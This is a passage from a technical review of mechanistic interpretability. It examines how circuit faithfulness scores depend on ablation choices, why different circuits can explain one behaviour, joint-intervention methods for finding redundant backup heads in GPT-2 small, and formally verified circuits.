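The IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference by the first criterion. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this figure depends heavily on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages over other prompts, at the token positions where the circuit did not use those heads. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100%. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues ablated at every position, and also when they used values from single prompts instead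 of averages. For the same circuit and task, some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero.

The score even depends on whether one averages before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. Neither score shows that the circuit is off by 1 on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's score also varies widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

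The unit of ablation can matter even more. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that appeared in their circuits under all five kinds of prompt, Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of about 12% on the copying task. A more permissive evaluation, which they describe as standard in most of this work, keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. This raised the accuracy by 85 percentage points, although most of the added connections were not part of the circuit under test.

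The choice of ablation also determines which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a Tracr model that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces the edge's signal with an identical one from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but checked their results against the correct circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

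### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with statistical tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit should beat the model on 40% to 60% of prompts.
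- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should do more damage than removing edges from random paths added to the circuit for comparison.

They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The Tracr circuits behaved as expected, but none of the other four passed the equivalence test. Two of those four come from very small models. The one for continuing repeated text passed the other two tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for IOI and for completing a later year, failed all three tests.

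These circuits are still far from arbitrary. In an easier test, Shi and colleagues found that both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But they also found that removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, or about half from the other circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

The independence test is the most relevant of the three ideal tests to missing backups. It removes the entire circuit at once, so it doesn't require a search over subsets. Both GPT-2 circuits failed it, which means that some information about the task remains outside them. A pass is harder to interpret because independence is the null hypothesis, so a circuit can pass simply because the test used too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a real dependence.

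Removing the whole circuit can also disable the backups. If someone ablates the S-inhibition heads along with the name movers, the backup name movers no longer receive the signal about which name to copy, so the ablation doesn't reveal them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that many edges in their circuits were interchangeable, yet for 69 of the 75 circuits, removing the whole circuit reduced accuracy to zero. The circuits share a core that the model needs, and removing a whole circuit always removes that core too.

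### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A faithfulness score could still be useful for choosing between circuits, even if its absolute value means little. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit would normally preserve more of the behaviour. They used KL divergence to score each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they replaced the values of everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts, and measured how often the circuit's answer matched the intact model's. For the later-year task, they counted valid years instead. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on this second measure.

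They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks. On the four tasks that use ordinary trained models, and with resample ablation for the faithfulness score as well, these were the results:

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in a misranked pair |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP, which learns a mask for each edge | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
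| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

The losses are small. Each circuit ran three times on each of the 100 prompts, so one or two percentage points correspond to roughly three to six answers out of 300. Many of the circuits were nearly equal in quality, and some of the misrankings are probably noise from comparing similar circuits on two small sets of prompts. The faithfulness score still carries information, since a coin toss would misrank about half of all untied pairs. Misranking rates were lower overall on the ten tasks from InterpBench, a benchmark of semi-synthetic models whose circuits are known in advance.

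Geng and colleagues also made alternative circuits by swapping some components of a published circuit for others. On the later-year task, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the pairs, and the circuits it wrongly favoured were 25.5 points worse on average. The error is serious, but the second measure still used resample ablation, so much of the conflict may come from the difference between the two ablations, as in the work of Miller and colleagues. When both measures used resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs on this task.

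They attribute these errors to context distortion, in which replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. The circuit containing only $b$ is an extreme case, since $b$ works only because the evaluation has disabled $p$. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error was at least half a point and appeared on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, some choice of connections reversed the ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the connection groups they worked with was enough.

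This is good evidence that context distortion contributes to the errors in these pairs. It does not show how often distortion causes misranking in general, because the pairs were selected and up to 50 sets of connections were tried on each. Restored signals can also supply information that neither circuit would have computed.

The second measure, used to judge which circuit is better, is also behavioural. It tests whether a circuit gives the model's answers while the rest of the network is ablated, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can do this without being the mechanism the model uses. In the backup network, $p$ alone and $b$ alone would both get perfect scores. The misrankings therefore show that faithfulness scores can disagree with another measure of behaviour, but not how often faithfulness scores favour the wrong mechanism.

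### Many circuits for one behaviour

If $p$ and $b$ both get perfect scores, other circuits may too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the circuits with perfect scores in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to compute XOR. It contained 85 different circuits that gave the right answer every time with everything else deleted. On average, each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in more than 500 ways.

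Many of the 85 circuits presumably contain one another, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit usually gives another perfect circuit. But Méloux and colleagues found that favoring smaller circuits still did not single out one explanation. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size and shrank when a network had to learn several logic gates at once. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

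The problem persists in transformers trained on large amounts of text, though they may have less freedom because they have to fit many tasks into the same weights. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. When they repeated the search with new samples from the same set of prompts, two circuits shared on average 56% of their combined edges.

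Changing the settings could have a larger effect. For the later-year task in one of the Llama models, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with 10 and 28 edges. The circuits' answers differed from the model's on 20% and 19% of prompts, so they matched it about equally well, but they shared only three edges.

Some of this instability comes from differences between prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the exact effect of removing an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. For EAP's estimates of this effect, the variation was often larger than the average. A ranking of edges based on such numbers changes easily with the sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat each search on resampled prompts and report how much the circuits overlap. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but the circuits their study found on resampled prompts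 gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts on average, so the circuits' disagreement with one another partly reflects how poor many of them were.

That objection does not apply to the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose ACDC circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same kind of prompt, yet circuits from different runs performed equally well. The researchers also swapped the model's internal state at the last position between prompts made of common tokens and prompts made of rare ones. Except in the smallest model, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, which suggests that the model represents both kinds of prompt the same way.

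As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same methods did find circuits that differed in both structure and function. Their conclusion that different circuits can reflect one mechanism is therefore well supported for the copying task, at the level of whole heads and MLPs. The copying circuits might still differ in function at a finer level, such as features inside a head.

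Keeping only the edges that every run finds can lose most of a circuit's accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found with all five kinds of prompt recovered just 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those found with at least three of the five recovered nearly all of it. Redundancy would explain this, since two interchangeable components can each be missing from some runs. Combining the circuits from all runs would recover both.

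### What the score certifies

With its conditions written out, a typical circuit faithfulness score is

$$S(C)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\; d\big(M(x),\,M(x\mid \text{everything outside } C \text{ set to } a)\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $d$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $a$ stands for the replacement values. A good score certifies that the circuit can nearly reproduce the model's output, on average over prompts like those in $D$, when the rest of the network is held at $a$.

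The restriction to $D$ matters in practice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, such as "Mary had a good day." GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual prompts. The S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the original templates don't contain. A score measured on those templates is no evidence that the circuit explains the new errors.

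The replacement values similarly limit the claim. If $a$ comes from other prompts about people and shops, it already carries whatever those prompts have in common, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the part that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model chooses between the two names.

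Every run used to compute $S(C)$ also leaves the whole circuit in place, so the score can't be used to predict what the model will do when part of the circuit fails. Testing that requires removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. If those components can compensate for each other, the test has to remove several of them at once.

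## Tests that intervene on several components at once

Intervening on several variables at once can reveal causes that single interventions miss because of cancellation or redundancy. Mazaheri and colleagues worked out which joint interventions are needed for causal graphs, and what remains unknown without them.

### A weaker assumption about immediate effects

Interventional faithfulness requires an intervention on a variable to change everything downstream of it. Mazaheri and colleagues require a response only from the variable's "most immediate children", where no other path can cancel the effect. B is a most immediate child of A if the edge A → B is the only directed path from A to B. In their gene example, A affects C both directly and through B, so B is a most immediate child of A and C is not. C may therefore fail to respond to A without violating their weaker assumption. Every variable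 that affects anything has at least one most immediate child, because no path through its other children can lead to the child that comes first in the causal order.

The full condition, intervention-immediacy faithfulness, also covers experiments in which some variables are already fixed. If the edge A → C is the only path from A to C that avoids the fixed variables, then also intervening on A must change C. In the gene example, intervening on A must change C once B is fixed.

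In a linear system, cancellation never violates this condition. If the response must be at least $\lambda$ per unit of change, the condition holds exactly when every coefficient is at least $\lambda$ in absolute value. The earlier graph, in which one variable acts on another through eight parallel intermediates, has 16 coefficients. If these are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 15% of such systems violate the condition at $\lambda = 0.01$, because at least one coefficient is below 0.01 in absolute value. More than 99.9% violate strong faithfulness at 0.01, though that threshold applies to correlations.

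The algorithm that relies on the condition has two steps:

1. Intervene on each variable alone and draw an arrow to every variable that changes. Then add an arrow from each variable to everything one can reach from it by following arrows.
2. For each arrow X → Y, find the smallest set of variables that blocks every other path from X to Y. Fix that set, then intervene on X as well. If Y does not change, delete the arrow.

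In the gene example, changing A changes B, and changing B changes C, so step 1 adds an arrow from A to C even though changing A didn't change C. In step 2, changing A does change C while B is held fixed, so the arrow stays.

The largest joint intervention in step 2 consists of X and its blocking set. The connectivity of two variables with no edge between them is the size of their smallest blocking set, which equals the largest number of paths between them that share no intermediate variable. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the whole graph if the experimenter can intervene at once on one more variable than the largest connectivity between any two non-adjacent variables. Adjacent variables do not count, because the algorithm correctly keeps the arrow between them when it cannot find a small enough blocking set. The number of experiments grows with the square of the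 number of variables.

With eight parallel intermediates, the experimenter has to intervene on the source and all eight intermediates at once, nine variables in total. If the limit is eight, the algorithm keeps a false direct edge from the source to the target. In general, a limit of $k$ variables leaves a false edge between two variables whenever separating them requires intervening on $k$ or more others. With $k=1$, for example, the algorithm cannot distinguish the chain A → B → C from the same chain with an additional edge from A to C. The limit never removes true edges as long as the assumption holds.

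The interventions also have to be strong. In simulations with ten variables and about 25 edges, the unrestricted algorithm made about four errors per graph when an intervention shifted a variable by ten standard deviations of the noise. With shifts of one standard deviation, it did about as well as methods that use independence tests.

### What carries over when the wiring is known

Circuit researchers already know the edges, so they do not need this algorithm to recover them. Its bound on the size of joint interventions does not help either. In a transformer, the only non-adjacent components are heads in the same layer, and no path connects them. The largest connectivity between non-adjacent components is therefore zero, and by the theorem single interventions are enough to recover the wiring. But this does not show how many components one must ablate together to find the ones that matter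 for a task. One could apply the theorem to a sparser graph that contains only the connections that matter, but finding that graph is the goal of circuit discovery.

The strategy of looking at immediate effects does transfer. In the toy network with cancelling pathways, noising $u$ leaves the output $y$ unchanged but changes $a$ and $b$, and noising either $a$ or $b$ changes $y$. Step 1 would therefore link $u$ to $y$. Step 2 would patch a single edge instead of holding every component on the other paths fixed.

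The condition tolerates any amount of cancellation in a linear system, but a single duplicate can violate it. In the network $y=\max(a,b)$, the edge from $a$ to $y$ is the only path between them, so the condition requires $y$ to respond to $a$. Noising $a$ does not change $y$, however, because $b$ keeps $y$ at 1. The dormant backup also violates the condition, because noising it replaces a 0 with another 0. Step 1 draws no arrow in either case, so step 2 never tests the connection.

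Whether the condition fails also depends on the value the experimenter inserts. Mazaheri and colleagues assume a single fixed intervention for each variable, such as knocking out a gene, which is similar to noising. Setting $a$ to 1 on the corrupted prompt does raise $y$, so intervening in both directions is an obvious remedy for this kind of redundancy.

### Noising and denoising together

Chen and colleagues built a method on this idea. They describe the inputs to a component as forming one of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input makes a separate contribution. For a gate with two inputs, the search methods recover the following edges:

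| Gate | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both edges | One edge with ACDC or edge pruning, none with EAP |
| OR | One edge with ACDC or edge pruning, none with EAP | Both edges |
| ADDER | Both edges | Both edges |

Experiments in one-layer toy transformers confirmed these results. The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, so a search that rewards both faithfulness and small size will drop the other OR edges, however well it works.

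The proposed remedy is to run the search in both directions, noising and denoising, and combine the results. ACDC then deletes an edge only if the sum of its effects in the two directions is small. EAP adds gradient estimates from the clean and corrupted prompts. Edge pruning learns a separate set of masks for each direction and averages them. This roughly doubles the compute needed for a search, but still takes much less than testing combinations of edges.

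Chen and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 small on IOI, the later-year task and a grammatical agreement task, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if the combined circuit contains more of the duplicates. The difference was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. On IOI, two edge-pruning circuits of 1,000 edges from different random seeds differed in about 90 fewer edges when the search used both directions. For ACDC, the reduction was about 22 edges.

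The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, so researchers who look only at faithfulness would see little reason to switch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

Chen and colleagues also use the two separate searches to classify edges. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly joined heads from the same group, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head, which is a plausible place for redundancy. AND gates tended to join different groups, such as the duplicate token and previous token heads that feed an induction head.

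To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component. Removing a second AND edge added little to the damage from the first, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but that is partly because they chose edges that noising had already failed to find.

The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains some ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the rule mislabels them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges. But then the number of edges found only in one circuit always equals the number found only in the other, so the rule must produce as many AND edges as OR edges, and these counts cannot show how common redundancy is. In the combined circuits, the proportions depended on the search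 method. ACDC produced roughly equal numbers of all three kinds, whereas EAP and edge pruning produced far fewer OR edges.

Chen and colleagues' claim that any circuit is a combination of these three gates is too strong, because none of the gates describes the dormant backup in the toy network, which becomes active when another component is absent. Patching in either direction misses both this backup and the component $u$, whose paths cancel, so adding the two scores does not reveal them.

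### What changes once the primary components are gone

To find a dormant backup, one has to disable the component it backs up. Gong and colleagues turned this into a score, conditional co-ablation (CoAx). The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. Let $z_M$ be the model's logits after ablating the set of components $M$. The score of any other component $u$ is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

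The first term is the size of $u$'s effect after the primary set is removed, and the second is its size in the intact model. The size $\mathcal{E}$ of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change. A component whose effect is the same size in both states gets a score of zero, however large that effect is.

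**Why intact-state scores can fail.** Gong and colleagues prove with a small example that no score based only on a component's own behaviour in the intact model can be sure to find a dormant backup. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is ablated. Two other components, $b$ and $n$, both have an output of 1, and the logits are

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,b\big]\,w,$$

where $w$ is a fixed change in the logits. The component $n$ does not appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant. In the intact model $q=1$, and the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $b$. The two components therefore have the same output, the same gradient (zero) and the same ablation effect (zero). Any score computed from these three quantities must be equal for both. With the primary set removed, the bracket equals $b$, so ablating $b$ takes away $w$ while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

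The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are typical. It also doesn't rule out scores that compare components with one another. One such score ranks heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers. On IOI, it works almost as well as CoAx without ablating anything, but it too requires knowing the name movers.

A second proof connects the score to interaction effects. The effect of ablating a set is the sum of its members' separate effects and all the interactions among them. Subtracting the sum for $S$ from the sum for $S$ and $u$ together leaves only the terms that involve $u$. Subtracting $u$'s separate effect as well leaves the total of its interactions with every non-empty subset of $S$.

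For three name movers, this total has seven terms. CoAx measures it without calculating the terms one by one, so scoring the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small takes 283 ablation experiments. Calculating only the pairwise terms separately would take 567. However, interactions with opposite signs can cancel within the total.

**Recovering the IOI backups.** Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores rank the eight known backup heads above the other 133. They measured this by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 0.5.

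| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | Primary set removed | 0.758 |
| Attribution patching, difference | Both | 0.911 |
| GradDrop, difference | Both | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since gradient methods do nearly as well when they also compare them. Despite CoAx's high ROC-AUC, only four of its top eight heads are known backups, and its top 20 contains six of the eight known backups. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them gives an ROC-AUC of 0.984 and puts all eight in the top 20. Gong and colleagues prefer the difference because the ratio is unstable when a component has almost no effect in the intact model.

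This test is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model alone. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and would copy it but contribute little directly, and found five, three of which were known backups. CoAx reached 0.983 on this set and single ablation reached 0.444, so the result does not depend on how Wang and colleagues chose their labels.

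They then added CoAx's top eight heads to a version of the IOI circuit without backups. To measure incompleteness, they removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and calculated the gap between the resulting drops in logit difference. The gap was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 with CoAx's heads added, and 0.50 with eight random heads added instead. It was 0.30 for the circuit with the known backups.

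However, ranking heads only by the size of their effect after the removal gave an even smaller gap, 0.18, although only one of the top eight heads was a known backup. Removing those eight along with the name movers also matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely than removing CoAx's eight did. Adding the wrong heads can therefore produce a small gap. The test also covers only one subset of the circuit, the name movers, whereas full completeness concerns every subset.

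CoAx requires the user to know the primary set $S$ already. An incomplete set is not a serious problem, since a single name mover gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Wrong members do more harm. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Using the S-inhibition heads as the primary set gave 0.69. Different groups of heads may have different backups, so this lower score is not a failure of the method, but it means that each candidate primary set needs its own search.

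The evidence outside IOI is weaker. Gong and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to repair by removing the primary set and then fixing the head at its intact output. This measure's rank correlation with CoAx averaged only 0.12 across four kinds of primary set, though it was positive in 11 of 12 tests. In eight other models, they removed four induction heads along with the ten heads that CoAx ranked highest. In every model, this did more damage than removing random heads, by a factor that averaged 6.7 across model families. But GradDrop reached a factor of 6.9 without removing any primary set first, so CoAx had no clear advantage in this test.

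The three toy networks show how these approaches complement one another. The first method in the table ablates components one at a time and records every downstream change, as in step 1 of the algorithm for causal graphs.

| Component | Single ablations, all changes recorded | Noising plus denoising | CoAx |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ in $\max(a,b)$ | Misses it | Finds it | Finds either one if the other is the primary set |
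| $p$, the primary component | Misses its link to the output | Finds it | Needs it as the primary set |
| $b$, its dormant backup | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if $p$ is the primary set |
| $u$, with cancelling paths | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it if the primary set is $a$ or $b$, but not if it is $c$ |

None of the methods finds everything alone. But denoising identifies $p$, which can serve as the primary set that CoAx requires, and removing $p$ then exposes $b$. This works in the toy network, though it is an open question whether it works reliably in trained models.

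### Theories that single patches cannot tell apart

Another way to decide when joint tests are necessary is to ask which explanations the existing tests rule out. Kadu and colleagues define the "blind space" of an experiment as the set of differences between theories that are zero in every state the experiment reaches. Repeating the experiment will not distinguish two theories whose difference lies in this space.

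The percentages mentioned earlier come from counting dimensions. The count assumes that each component's output is a single number and that each component responds linearly to earlier ones. A theory is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in the outputs of $k$ components, which has $\binom{d+k}{k}$ coefficients. Patching one component at a time tests the polynomial along $k$ straight lines through the clean state. On each line, the polynomial has $d+1$ coefficients, and all the lines share one point, so the results fix only $1+kd$ numbers.

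| Components | Coefficients in a cubic theory | Fixed by single patches | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |
| 26, as in the IOI circuit | 3,654 | 79 | 97.8% |

Patching one component at a time leaves exactly one coefficient undetermined for each pair of components in a quadratic theory. Patching components jointly can determine these coefficients. Testing every combination of four values per component determines any cubic theory, but this requires 16 joint states for two components and 1,024 for five.

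These figures apply to straight-line connections. Single patches miss fewer interactions when the connections are curved, because a curved response takes the components through a wider variety of states. If the connection has the form of a normalisation, the simplest polynomial that single patches miss has degree five. If it is a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, they miss no polynomial of any degree. This fits the earlier finding that single patches in trained models always detected cubic interactions at least partially.

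The percentages also describe possible theories rather than the network itself. Most of the undetermined coefficients could be close to zero, so the size of an interaction has to be measured. A network whose components' effects simply add would be easy to describe, even if single patches could not prove that they add.

### Does a head's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test for this. Suppose that patching a name mover changes the logit difference by some amount, and a researcher wants to assume that the change would be the same after altering an S-inhibition head. Let $Y(s,m)$ be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head has output $s$ and the name mover has output $m$, and let $s_0$ and $m_0$ be their clean outputs. The test computes

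$$T=\big[Y(s,m)-Y(s,m_0)\big]-\big[Y(s_0,m)-Y(s_0,m_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the name mover's effect with the altered S-inhibition head, and the second is its effect with the clean one. If $T$ is zero, the name mover has the same effect in both cases. Ordinary single patches give only the second bracket, because patching the S-inhibition head alone also changes the name mover's output, which is then generally neither $m$ nor $m_0$.

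The test covered all 12 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small, with three prompts and 256 combinations of outputs for each pair and prompt. Of the 36 runs, 31 remained after discarding those in which the output barely varied or an error occurred. In the median run, $T$ had a typical size of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Some individual combinations deviated more, and the largest deviation within a run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

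A replication with 24 new prompts from eight templates met both size criteria that Kadu and colleagues had set in advance. The stricter one required $T$ to stay below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect. That range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so the criterion would allow deviations of roughly 6.5% of that typical effect. They had also planned a comparison with heads that play no known role in IOI, but most of those heads' interactions were too small to distinguish from rounding errors.

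This result eases concern about one kind of interaction, because the later network combines the two outputs almost additively when the experimenter fixes both. In an ordinary run, where the name mover's output is not fixed, ablating an S-inhibition head should still change the name mover's contribution.

The same data show that single patches are a poor basis for inferring $T$. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic theory to the single-patch results and used it to predict $T$. The typical error was 7.45 logits, whereas predicting zero every time gave an error of 0.010. Measuring $T$ directly takes only two extra runs per combination, so there is little reason to estimate it for a pair already chosen.

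### The cost of testing combinations

Choosing the pair is the difficult part. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues report how long it takes to ablate every head once on 48 prompts with a single GPU, which gives a rough idea of the cost of larger searches at the same speed:

| Model | Every head | Every pair | Every triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 144 heads | 2.9 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 hours |
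| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 heads | 3 minutes | 26 hours | 1 year |

Testing every pair of heads is therefore feasible, even in a model with 8 billion parameters, so combinatorial explosion is a weaker reason to skip this test than the literature suggests. There are far more pairs at the level of edges, though. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, which form roughly 500 million pairs, and testing those at the same speed would take about four months.

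Testing pairs is also not enough for the best-known case of redundancy, the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. There are 11 of these heads, and the model has about $9\times10^{15}$ possible sets of 11 heads. Testing them all would take around six million years. CoAx avoids this search by ablating the name movers together, but it can do so only because Wang and colleagues had already identified them.

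Without such a starting point, a researcher could use each head in turn as the primary set, which amounts to testing every pair. This would reveal two interchangeable heads, because removing one makes the behaviour depend on the other, but it would miss three heads that can each produce the behaviour alone, because the third still produces it when any two are removed.

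## Circuits with mathematical guarantees

Joint interventions test a wider range of states, but every method so far still compares a circuit with its model on a finite sample of inputs and patched values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) present algorithms that return circuits proven to stay close to the model on every input in a chosen region. They tested the algorithms only on small vision networks, but much of their theory about which parts a search can safely delete applies to any model.

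### Agreement over a whole region

Suppose a network computes $y=x+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ and a circuit keeps only the first term. At $x=0.5$ their outputs are equal, so a search that tests only this input would delete the second term. At $x=0.6$ the outputs differ by 0.4.

Hadad and colleagues define two properties that rule out such surprises. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and let $C(x;a)$ be the circuit's output when the components outside the circuit have the values $a$.

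- A circuit is input-robust if $|C(z;a)-M(z)|\le\delta$ for every input $z$ in a region $Z$, with $a$ held fixed, for example at zero.
- A circuit is patching-robust if $|C(x;h(z))-M(x)|\le\delta$ for every $z$ in $Z$, where $h(z)$ stands for the values that the outside components take when the model runs on $z$. Here the circuit's own input $x$ stays fixed.

In the experiments, the region contains every image that differs from a given one by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. Patching robustness resembles resample ablation but covers every replacement value that inputs in the region can produce.

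A neural network verifier called α,β-CROWN checks these properties. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. It either proves that no input in the region gives a forbidden output, finds one that does, or runs out of time. α,β-CROWN calculates upper and lower bounds on the output from the bounds on the input. If the output bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and bounds each case separately.

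Verifiers normally examine one network, but these properties involve two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model to a copy of its circuit and treat the pair as a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and everything outside the circuit is fixed at $a$ in the copy. The verifier checks that their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. For patching robustness, the full model runs on $z$ and passes the values of its non-circuit components to the copy, which runs on $x$. The verifier compares the copy's output with the known value $M(x)$.

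In the example above, the two halves differ by $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$. For $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference ranges from 0 to 0.4, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the verifier would reject the circuit.

### Four kinds of minimality

The whole model always agrees with itself, so a guarantee of agreement is useful only for a circuit that is also small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a network with two binary inputs and six parts:

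$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

The network outputs the XOR ($\oplus$) of all six parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The equal parts cancel in pairs, so the network outputs $x_2$. A removed part contributes 0, and a circuit passes only if it outputs $x_2$ for all four combinations of inputs.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
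| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks agreement | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks agreement | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks agreement | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit that agrees has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ shows how a circuit can still give the right answer when two parts are removed together, but not when either one is removed alone. Both $v_2$ and $v_3$ equal $x_1$, so they cancel. If only one is removed, the other no longer cancels and the output becomes $x_1\oplus x_2$. If both are removed, the remaining part, $v_1$, gives the right answer.

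Hadad and colleagues give $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ as an example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal. This seems to be a slip, because removing any one of the five parts changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a correct example, since $v_6$ is always 0 and removing it doesn't change the output.

### When adding a part breaks the circuit

Greedy search, the procedure behind ACDC, goes through the parts once and deletes each one whose removal preserves agreement. In the XOR network, it deletes only $v_6$, whatever the order, and returns five parts although one part would be enough. Further passes do not help, because removing any one of those five breaks agreement.

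The same thing happens in the earlier network $y=a-b+c$ if all three parts equal $x$. Hadad and colleagues use a network of almost this form to prove that greedy search can fail to find a subset-minimal circuit. With $m$ cancelling pairs, greedy search keeps all $2m+1$ parts even though $c$ alone gives the same output, so the circuit it finds can be arbitrarily larger than necessary.

Greedy search fails here because agreement with the model is not monotonic. A condition is monotonic if a circuit that meets it still meets it after any parts are added. In this network, $c$ alone agrees with the model, but $a$ and $c$ together give twice the model's output, and $b$ and $c$ together give zero.

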